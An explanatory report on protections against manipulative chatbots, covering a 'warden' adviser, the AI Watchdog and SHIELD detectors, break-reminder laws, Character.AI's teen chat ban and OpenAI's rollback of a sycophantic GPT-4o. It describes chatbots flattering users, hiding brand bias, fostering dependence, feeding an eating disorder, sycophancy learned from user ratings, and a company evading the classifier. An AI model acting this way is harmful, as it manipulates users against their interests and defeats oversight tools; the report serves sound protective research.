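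Wachowiak and colleagues used simulated users to test whether the content of the warden's advice matters. Manipulation succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could send full notes than when it could send only a fixed risk warning. They also tried simulated users who had no warden but were told to be sceptical and watch for pressure. This worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. Both results suggest that the content matters, but simulated users follow written advice much more closely than people do, so the results are weak evidence on this question.

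An experiment with people could settle this question by adding two groups, one that receives only fixed alerts and one whose warden never writes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) made a similar comparison of warnings shown before a conversation. One version said that AI models can present information selectively, and another also said which side the AI had been instructed to argue. The same question applies to tools that show generic alerts or make users stop and reflect.

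How the notes work also affects the false positives. If they make people generally wary, they will put people off good advice too, and better wording won't help much. If people respond to the reasons in a note, a more accurate warden could keep most of the benefit while putting fewer people off good advice. A warden that still prevented 35 points of manipulation but lowered honest assistants' success by only 2 points would be worth having even if the rate of manipulation were much lower than 20%.

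### Privacy and the warden's own bias

A warden has to read the whole conversation to give useful advice, and that conversation may include the user's debts, illnesses or marital problems. If another company runs the warden, that company receives this information too. A warden that followed the user from one website to another would collect more information about them than any single chatbot could.

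Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's own device. Encouragingly, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop, was among the wardens in their simulations that best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest assistants alone. In the rental scams, however, the two models that ran locally did worst. Until someone tests small wardens with real users, people who want a private warden may have to accept a less reliable one.

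Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might also be biased against some value systems or demographic groups. For instance, it might treat a religious argument as emotional pressure and a financial one as neutral information. To detect this, researchers could give it matched conversations that differ only in the values the assistant appeals to, and compare how many notes it writes for each.

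The investment conversations already show a milder problem, even though the warden had no hidden goal. Some participants were inclined to avoid the worst possible outcome, and the warden reinforced this while presenting the honest broker's focus on average returns as possible manipulation. Preferring safety is reasonable for someone who can't afford a loss, but here the warden pushed participants away from their stated goal of maximising their returns.

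Participants had few ways of telling good notes from bad ones. They rated their trust in the warden 3.9 out of 5, although it sometimes warned them about honest assistants. That trust would be valuable to a company that sells investment funds, so it matters who runs the warden as well as which model it uses. The saver would have some protection if each note quoted the suspect sentence and gave a reason she could check, such as a figure that didn't match the fund's official terms.

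## A browser tool that flags manipulative replies

A warden gives advice about the particular conversation, while a simpler tool names the kind of manipulation a reply may contain and leaves the user to decide what to do. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, August 2026) describes such a tool, developed mainly at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers intended it to be a browser extension, but the prototype they tested ran on a web page with its own chatbot.

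After each exchange, the software sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model that acts as a classifier. If the classifier finds a dark pattern (a move that steers users against their own interests), an animated dog beside the chat starts barking. The alert shows the name of the suspected pattern and a question about the reply, without giving a verdict or changing the reply. The researchers chose a dog partly because people tend to overlook text banners and partly because a human-like adviser would itself have been one of the patterns.

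On a price-comparison website, the browser tool might alert a saver when the chatbot praises a fund at length but gives a savings account one flat sentence. The alert might prompt her to consider whether the chatbot had described both products fairly, but it would not tell her about a withdrawal charge.

### The five patterns

The categories come from *DarkBench* (2025), a test for dark patterns in language models.

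| Pattern | What the classifier looks for | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Empty flattery of the user | A compliment on the user's taste, followed by a suggestion |
| Brand bias | A much longer or warmer description of one option | Two or three warm sentences about one hotel and one plain sentence about another |
| Anthropomorphization | A claim to feelings, memories or lived experience | A claim to remember the smell of bread |
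| Sneaking | A topic the user never raised, presented as if it followed naturally | An unrequested topic slipped into an answer |
| Harmful generation | Encouragement to ignore risks to health, safety, privacy or the environment, or a falsehood stated as fact | Advice to put client names in a presentation |

The rule for sycophancy covers flattery but not agreement, so it could miss a chatbot that endorsed a bad plan without complimenting the user. The DarkBench paper acknowledges in its ethics statement that its choice and definition of patterns may reflect the researchers' perspectives.

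### How accurate the classifier was

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 90 replies from scripted conversations and chose Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose labels matched the script 92% of the time. Its scores imply that it flagged 28 of the 30 replies scripted to be manipulative and five of the other 60. The weakest model flagged 54 of those 60.

The 92% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of nine models on the same replies they used to score it. In the experiment, agreement with the script fell to about 80%. Each participant saw 28 replies, ten of them with a planned pattern. On average, the classifier missed 1.3 of the ten and flagged 4.4 of the other 18. A classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with the script 64% of the time.

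The script was also an imperfect standard, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies during the conversation and sometimes failed to produce the planned pattern. Two of the researchers read 150 replies without knowing which ones were supposed to contain a pattern. Each found one in 45 of the 51 planned cases and in two of the 99 others. Some of the classifier's apparent misses may therefore have been correct. But it flagged about a quarter of the replies meant to be harmless, compared with 2% for each researcher, so most of those alerts were probably false positives.

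### Five groups and two tasks

The 150 participants, all in the US, planned a week in Paris and then researched the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. In each task, the chatbot used all five patterns at fixed points, and participants made a decision after each one. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative, and participants could check both listings. The researchers measured compliance, the share of these decisions in which people did what the chatbot favoured. Participants could also click a flag on any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

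The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. The control group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the five patterns beforehand, known as prebunking, and one of them also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups had no briefing but received alerts during the chat. One group could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to type a response before the conversation would continue. Both writing requirements were forms of cognitive forcing.

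| Group | Compliance | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissible alerts complied significantly less than the control group. The difference was 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 points, calculated from the spread of results within each group. Half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissible alerts. But compliance was only 6.3 points lower with these alerts than with the simple briefing, which could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it is better to warn people beforehand or at the moment of manipulation.

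### Why a written response may not have helped

Poonsiriwong and colleagues predicted that alerts with a written response would protect people best. Instead, that group's compliance was 9.3 points higher than with dismissible alerts, though the difference was not significant (95% interval from about 1 point lower to 20 points higher). The study gives no sign that the writing helped, but doesn't show that it did harm. Reliably detecting a true difference of 9.3 points would take more than 70 people per group.

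The evidence on cognitive forcing was already mixed. Earlier research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI in single decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, none of the three versions tested reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations.

In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants in the written-response group had to respond to about 13 alerts in 28 turns, about four of them at points where the script had no dark pattern. The researchers set no minimum length, so a participant could type "ok" and move on. The result is weak evidence about the effect of a single well-chosen question before an important decision, such as asking the saver to write down the fund's fees before she transfers £5,000.

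Writing may also backfire. The researchers suggest that people who have to explain themselves may end up justifying a choice they already favoured. The written-response group had the highest compliance of the five groups on the two decisions with brand bias, but the researchers did not test whether this difference was statistically significant.

### Less compliance without more reported manipulation

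Dismissible alerts changed what people did but did not measurably change how much manipulation they reported. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and flagging did not differ significantly between groups. Afterwards, participants rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings of the control group (3.51) and the group with dismissible alerts (3.12) did not differ significantly, even though the second group had received about 13 alerts, each naming a suspected pattern.

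The flag button may explain part of this. People gained nothing by clicking it and had little reason to mark a reply that the dog had already marked. The written-response group flagged the fewest replies, even though its members had just answered alerts about most replies. The low number of flags is therefore weak evidence that people didn't notice the manipulation.

The final ratings are harder to explain this way. Participants may have thought that many of the alerts were mistaken, or that a compliment isn't manipulation even if a tool flags it. With groups of 30, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest rise in awareness.

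An alert may also work without convincing anyone. A question about a hotel recommendation could prompt people to check the ratings, whatever they think of the chatbot's motives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a quick cue can change behaviour without much deliberation, but they present this as a hypothesis because they didn't measure attention or deliberation.

The alerts may simply have made people more likely to refuse any suggestion. In eight of the ten decisions, participants could only accept or decline what the chatbot proposed, so general wariness would also have lowered compliance. The hotel decision is better evidence of protection, because people had to choose between two hotels and more of them chose the cheaper, better-rated one. Researchers could separate protection from wariness by testing whether the alerts also make people reject good suggestions, as the warden's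 notes sometimes did.

Across all five groups, participants flagged 4.0% of the sycophantic replies and complied with 77.0% of them. This compliance can't all be attributed to flattery, because each compliment came with a suggestion that some people would have accepted anyway, and nobody received the same suggestion without the compliment. Compliance was much lower for brand bias, at 29.3%, perhaps because people could compare two named options. The type of decision may affect compliance as much as the type of manipulation does.

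*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who recognised sycophancy in everyday use by noticing flattering words or by testing the chatbot with deliberately flawed reasoning. Someone busy planning a trip may have little reason to run such a test.

A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw a permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered their trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But it didn't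 significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The banner warned about the chatbot in general, while AI Watchdog flagged a particular reply just before a decision. That may be why only AI Watchdog changed behaviour, but the decisions also differed, since checking a hotel's rating is easier than working out whether you wronged a friend. In either case, a survey of awareness or trust would have misrepresented how well the warning protected people.

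### When the manipulation is subtle

AI Watchdog's classifier was tested on replies that were easier to classify than those it would process outside the laboratory. The researchers told GPT-4o to produce recognisable examples of each pattern and gave the classifier closely matching descriptions. Even people can find less obvious tactics hard to classify. In a study by Smith and colleagues, whose chatbot could use 17 tactics, two researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (agreement scores of 0.35 to 0.49). The two AI Watchdog researchers who checked the scripted replies had an agreement score of 0.78 on whether a pattern was present.

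Automatic detection is also less accurate when persuasion is subtle. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, published in January 2026, reports tests in which models rewrote persuasive human texts to make the persuasion harder to notice. The tests measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of persuasive texts caught. Scores were on average 20.42% lower for the rewrites than for the originals. For Llama 3.3 70B, the model AI Watchdog uses, the score on news articles fell from 0.746 to 0.458. The texts were news articles and online posts, so the drop may be larger or smaller for chat replies.

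A company could try to evade the tool by telling its chatbot to avoid compliments and describe every product at equal length, but this might make the chatbot less persuasive. In the bookshop experiment, chatbots that concealed their promotion sold fewer sponsored books than those that promoted them openly. The tool may still be useful if evading it has this effect.

### SHIELD, a detector for companion chatbots

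An earlier detector, SHIELD, was designed for chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to monitor these conversations and respond with a warning when it found a problem. SHIELD looks for encouragement of excessive attachment, violations of consent or boundaries, role-play involving abuse or crime, manipulation that keeps the user talking, and encouragement to withdraw from other people.

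The researchers sent 100 invented prompts to five chatbots. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the 498 replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of them (59%) and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies (5%), so 63% of its warnings were correct. Its instructions for this test included full definitions of the five problems. When they included only the problems' names, SHIELD flagged 30% of the inappropriate replies.

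Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced the rate of inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%. The lower rate counts every reply that SHIELD caught as a problem solved. But no users took part, so the test can't show whether anyone would have followed the warnings. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might ignore them, or switch SHIELD off if it slowed the conversation.

Each test conversation also consisted of one prompt and one reply, whereas unhealthy attachment can develop over weeks. "I'll miss you" may be harmless once but harmful after months in which the user has stopped seeing friends. A detector that checks one exchange at a time can't distinguish these cases. Because only one person judged the replies, the accuracy figures depend on what that person considered manipulative.

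### Warning fatigue

People tend to stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. The AI Watchdog study took 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to show whether users would still notice the warnings after a month. If the classifier kept flagging a quarter of harmless replies, someone who read 20 harmless replies a day would get about five false alarms.

Timing and appearance can affect alert fatigue. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded warnings less often when they didn't interrupt a task. In other research, people took longer to start ignoring warnings whose appearance changed. AI Watchdog generates a new question for each alert but always uses the same bark so that users will recognise it. This repetition may also make the bark easier to ignore.

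Smith and colleagues changed their design after interviewing 12 people who had tried an early version. Participants rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic, and some thought repeated warnings could become a burden. They preferred small tags directly under the suspicious replies. The final version interrupts the user once, after the chatbot's third reply, and then shows only tags, which the user can open or ignore. In an experiment, this version greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, so a tool may not need to interrupt people every time. But the experiment also covered only one conversation, and its tags did not depend on a classifier.

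### Running the classifier on the user's device

AI Watchdog has to read every message. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The prototype sent each exchange to a classifier that the researchers hosted. They argue that a public version must run the classifier on the user's own device.

Local processing would make it harder for outsiders to build profiles of vulnerable users, though the company behind the chatbot would still have the conversation. In the experiment, people who trusted AI more complied more often and reported less manipulation, but the correlations were modest and the researchers measured trust only after the tasks. Even so, a company that monitored millions of conversations might learn which users are easiest to steer.

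The classifier, Llama 3.3 70B, is too large for most laptops. It needs about 35 GB of memory even when compressed to four bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model). Smaller models fit more easily, but their results are uneven. As SHIELD's supervisor, Llama 3.1 8B caught at least half of the inappropriate replies, but it did badly on the rental scams. Llama Guard 4 12B, built to screen conversations for unsafe content, caught none of the inappropriate companion replies.

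A smaller classifier would therefore need its own test with users, since its accuracy or effect on behaviour might differ from the prototype's. Speed would matter too, because on a slow laptop the warning might appear after the user had booked the hotel.

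## Break reminders, time limits and the end of open-ended chat for minors

Break reminders and time limits depend on how long someone has been chatting, not on what the chatbot writes. Lawmakers have written such rules mainly for companion chatbots, out of concern about dependence more than persuasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, says the draft of China's rules targeted addiction and other psychological harms.

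The table compares the main measures. In most of them, the user can carry on chatting.

| Measure | Trigger | Can the user carry on? | Whom it covers | How the company learns a user's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminder | A long session, of unstated length | Yes, with one click | Users in general | No age needed |
| Character.AI's rule | Being under 18 | No, open-ended chat ends | Under-18s | Its own model and outside services, with face scans or ID as a fallback |
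| California's SB 243 | Every three hours of continuing chat | Yes | Users the company knows are minors | The law requires no check |
| New York's 2025 law | The start of a chat and every three hours | Yes | All users | No age needed |
| New York's 2026 law | Being under 18, or not confirmed as an adult | Yes, without the banned features | Minors and unconfirmed users | A choice of age checks |
| China's measures | Every two hours of continuous use | Yes | All users, with extra rules for minors | Registration, plus a duty to identify minors |

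### Reminders during long chats

OpenAI began showing break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. The pop-up pictured in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) includes the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to end the conversation. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear, but did not say how long a session must last before one appears, so outsiders can't check whether a particular user should have seen one.

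In the same post, OpenAI says that it doesn't measure success by time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These aims fit together well for someone who wants help with lab results, but less well for someone who comes back every evening for company, because a user who takes a break and returns the next day still counts as a returning user.

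California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to remind minors at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder must be on "by default", which seems to allow turning it off, although the law doesn't specify who may do so. Adults get no break reminder, and they get a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

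An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice to every user at the start of a chat and at least every three hours after that, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to chat more. A coalition of trade organisations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill. The final law interrupts only minors who have been chatting for three hours, and it has no rule about the rewards and encouragement that can keep people chatting.

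New York's 2025 law covers adults as well. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), companies must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. They must do this at the start of a chat, though they need not repeat this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. The notice need not suggest a break, even though Governor Kathy Hochul's office lists it under the heading "Interrupt extended use" in *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. The law took effect on 5 November 2025. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue under the law, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

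Most people who use a companion app already know that it is an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, argued that they still begin to treat the chatbot as a person, and that interrupting them with a notice that it is an AI disrupts their growing attachment. This is plausible, but on his account the interruption may matter as much as the information, and a suggestion to phone a friend might work better.

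China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Companies must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, as shown in the law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the measures. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the draft would have required companies to ask users to take a break, which is slightly firmer.

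In the full text of China's rules, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, and signs of excessive dependence trigger a separate pop-up saying that the content comes from an AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead lists the two-hour reminder among the steps for users who show those signs.

The Chinese measures also require companies to make it easy to leave. If a user asks to leave by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user there. A virtual girlfriend that answers "goodbye" with a plea for five more minutes would probably break this rule. This protection could matter more to a lonely user than a reminder about the time, because it removes a source of pressure to stay once the user has decided to stop.

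### What the timers miss

The Chinese timer counts only continuous use, so someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes six times a day may never see the two-hour reminder, despite spending five hours with it. In New York, the same person would see the notice once, at the start of the day's first chat, unless the company treated the separate chats as one continuing interaction. All five hours would count toward a limit on total daily use.

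The exemptions put much commercial persuasion outside these laws. California exempts chatbots used only for customer service, and China exempts customer service, question answering and work assistants that involve no continuing emotional interaction. The chatbot on the price-comparison website could therefore spend an afternoon trying to sell the saver the fund without having to give a reminder under either law.

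General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, so it may cover a chatbot that most people use for spreadsheets. The Carnegie Endowment saw the same uncertainty in the Chinese draft and thought the draft's scope would largely determine how burdensome the rules became. The exemptions in the final version help classify a pure work assistant, but they help less with a chatbot that both drafts a user's reports and consoles him about his divorce.

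### Character.AI's change for under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day at first and less over the following weeks, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2025). TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the phase-out began in the US on 24 November and then spread to other countries.

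The change followed several lawsuits. In one, the family of a 14-year-old who took his own life after months of talking to a chatbot alleged that inadequate safeguards had contributed to his death. The company cited regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is an unusual reason for a safeguard because it implies that a long relationship with a chatbot might be harmful even if a filter caught every inappropriate message.

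Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, gave a similar explanation to Mashable, in an interview that CCStartup reposted. He denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns and cited unanswered questions about the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers. He also mentioned that OpenAI had acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable. That would be a reason to limit the length of conversations, but it wouldn't by itself justify banning short ones.

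Teenagers can still use other parts of Character.ai. The main replacement for chat is Stories, in which they choose two or three characters and a genre, then write a premise or have the software generate one. The AI guides the narrative and teenagers steer it through choices, which the company promises will be frequent, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. A teenager who picks between two plot turns has less opportunity to tell a character about a bad day at school, so there is less basis for a relationship with the character. Stories restricts the form of the exchange, but an AI still writes for teenagers and the format gives them reasons to come back. Minors can also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

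A two-hour limit may still apply to the features left to teenagers after the ban on open-ended chat. In May 2026 the Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, described a teen version with restricted chat, a two-hour limit on daily use and no open-ended conversations with characters.

### How a company learns who is under 18

The ban depends on age checks. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* explains that Character.AI built its own model to estimate age and combined it with outside services such as Persona. EMARKETER reports that the company first judged age by the type of character a user chose to talk to. If these methods were insufficient, it could use facial recognition or government ID, according to TechBriefly (2025).

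Age-estimation models miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. SiliconANGLE put the number of users affected by the ban at about 10% of 20 million, or 2 million. If, hypothetically, a model identified 90% of those minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the 18 million adults, it would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults. One in three flagged users would then be an adult who had to prove their age, and 200,000 minors would keep full access.

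It is unclear how well the age checks work. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about them the day after the announcement. In August 2026, a guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, still told families that users only entered a date of birth, which they could easily fake. However, the guide also says that Character.AI "is working to" end open-ended chat for minors, which suggests that it was written before the change.

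The laws give companies very different incentives to find out whether a user is a minor. In California, companies must send break reminders to users they know to be minors, so a company that never asks users' ages may have to send fewer. China requires users to register and give their age. Companies there must take effective measures to identify minors, switch them to a special mode and give them a way to appeal. That mode must offer time limits and let parents see an overview of use, block particular characters and cap spending. Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and under-14s need a parent's consent for any other service the rules cover.

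New York's newer law treats users as minors unless they are confirmed to be adults. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a company may accept a user's own statement that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Unless state regulations set other methods, the company must offer more than one kind of age check, including at least one that doesn't use government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow legal exceptions.

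### From minutes to features

New York's new law bans features for minors that could make a chatbot persuasive or hard to leave. The chatbot may not flatter minors, claim a personal relationship with them or the role of an authority figure, present its output as personal opinions, or make emotional appeals. It also may not encourage secrecy or isolation, or use what a minor said about their health or private life in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The law sets no time limit and leaves the three-hour notice in place.

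These bans could apply from the first message, which makes them better suited than a timer to limiting persuasion. They also cover more products, because the law includes any generative AI with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. It exempts customer-service chatbots that can't respond on other topics, so it would not protect a 17-year-old saver from a comparison chatbot that discussed only financial products.

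California took a different approach in September 2026. Its new law requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, published by Boston 25 News. An auditor could examine why minors stay in long conversations, which the three-hour reminder does not address.

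Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared China's draft with the earlier New York and California laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026). Xin argued that US regulation lets people decide what relationship they want with an AI and intervenes mainly in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China's treats users as vulnerable and protects them more actively. New York's new law has narrowed that difference for minors, since New York and China now both ban simulated intimate relationships with them.

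### Time with chatbots, loneliness and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned each participant to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, and spent less time socialising with others.

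The study doesn't show that the extra time caused these problems. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to chat beyond a small daily minimum. Loneliness may lead people to chat more, chatting more may make them lonelier, or both. The study also had no group without a chatbot. If loneliness drives the use, a time limit could take away a comfort without making people less lonely.

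Participants averaged little more than five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four-week study, so the average participant would not have seen a three-hour reminder even if its timer had never reset. Most use was therefore far below the thresholds in the laws. The correlation with dependence does not support choosing three hours over one, and people who chat for three hours at a stretch may differ from these participants in other ways.

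Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of break reminders in a chatbot, so the evidence here is indirect and comes from other products. In *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?*, Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) compared 400,000 online gambling sessions before and 400,000 after a casino introduced a pop-up message. The message appeared after 1,000 consecutive bets. Nine times as many gamblers stopped at that point after the message was introduced, though the number was still small. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning the message at random, so other changes could have contributed to the increase.

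There is stronger evidence for limits that people set for themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022, *Digital Addiction*) ran a randomised experiment in which some smartphone users could set daily limits on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Having the option cut their use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants chose these limits in advance, so they are closer to a setting in ChatGPT than to a law that fixes the same interval for everyone. A conversation also differs from a feed of posts, and a user halfway through describing a family quarrel may find a pop-up more intrusive, or easier to ignore.

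A trial could assign chatbot users to get break reminders after 30 minutes, after two hours or not at all. It would need to measure their total use over a week as well as the length of each session, because someone who takes a break may start chatting again half an hour later. It should also measure loneliness and dependence, since a user who spends less time chatting may not feel any better.

### A quarter of an hour against a three-hour timer

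Conversations in the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes. Reminders in California and New York appear after three hours, and Character.AI's initial daily allowance was two hours. Neither can prevent a change of mind in the first 15 minutes. A ten-minute timer would interrupt more persuasion, but it would also interrupt most useful conversations, and users could still click "Keep chatting".

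Reminders are more likely to help with harms that build up over many long sessions. A user who has lost track of time can act on a reminder immediately. Reminders are less likely to help someone who knows it is three in the morning and keeps chatting because nobody else is awake. That person may need help with loneliness, which none of these timers provides.

Someone who trusts a companion chatbot after months of daily conversation could be more open to its advice about money or politics. A time limit that weakened the relationship might also make the chatbot less persuasive. The persuasion experiments mostly used single conversations with chatbots that participants had no prior relationship with, so they can't show how large this effect is.

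China's measures also forbid services from psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a company discovers that a user is suffering or about to suffer a major financial loss, it must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This is far more relevant than a two-hour reminder to someone about to send their savings to a fraudster. But a company can discover such a loss only by monitoring what people say, so the rule is worse for privacy than a simple timer.

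### Objections and replies

Teenagers lose the most under Character.AI's ban, including those who had used it harmlessly for jokes or writing practice. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises parents, acknowledges that AI companions can offer judgement-free support and might ease loneliness, though it says the evidence that they ease loneliness is shaky. It still recommends that nobody under 18 use them. A Common Sense Media survey, reported in El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. With demand that high, some teenagers who lose Character.AI will probably move to a service with weaker protections. The number of minors who leave Character.AI will therefore overstate how much minors' use of companions has fallen, though this doesn't make the ban useless.

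The ban is paternalistic, and societies accept more paternalism for children than for adults. Its weakness is that it treats a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. It also overrides parents who would prefer half an hour of supervised chat to a complete ban. China's measures give these parents more choice, except for the ban on virtual relatives and partners. Other parents would say that supervision is unrealistic when a child has a phone in their bedroom, and Character.AI said it acted partly on feedback from parents.

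Adults can be vulnerable too. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's measures for using a single criterion to define vulnerable groups, and propose that regulators also consider a person's mental state. A 40-year-old with severe depression may well need more protection than a teenager in good mental health. But to apply that rule, a company would have to judge its users' mental health, and would then hold very sensitive information about them.

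Age checks raise a milder form of the same problem, because adults must give up information so that the company can identify children. If a face scan leaks, it can't be changed the way a password can. New York's rules on deletion and alternatives to ID partly address this objection, but adults who would rather not prove their age will still get the version for minors. Timers that apply to everyone, like New York's three-hour notice, don't need an age check.

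Companies object mainly to New York's list of banned features. Business groups call the law unconstitutionally vague and overly broad (Atkins, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*, 2026). Tech:NYC, which represents the industry in the state, warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn (Geo News, *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, also finds several categories broad or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a chatbot tells a pupil that her essay has a strong opening, the law may treat this as either feedback or flattery.

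The objection is a strong one, though the attorney general could address part of it by issuing regulations with examples. A three-hour timer avoids the problem because it is easy for companies to program and for regulators to test. It would not interrupt the pupil with the essay, but it would also come too late for a teenager whom a chatbot had talked into something after twenty minutes.

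## Switching models in sensitive ChatGPT conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safeguard that switches ChatGPT to a different model when its software classifies a message as sensitive or emotional, even if the user has chosen a specific model. Many subscribers objected, partly because the switch took them away from GPT-4o, which some had grown attached to. An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April had already given the company reasons to worry about the model's effect on vulnerable people.

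### The April 2025 update and its rollback

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations about hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

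By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm, which was faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour replies that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of users also made the problem worse in some cases. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy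 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

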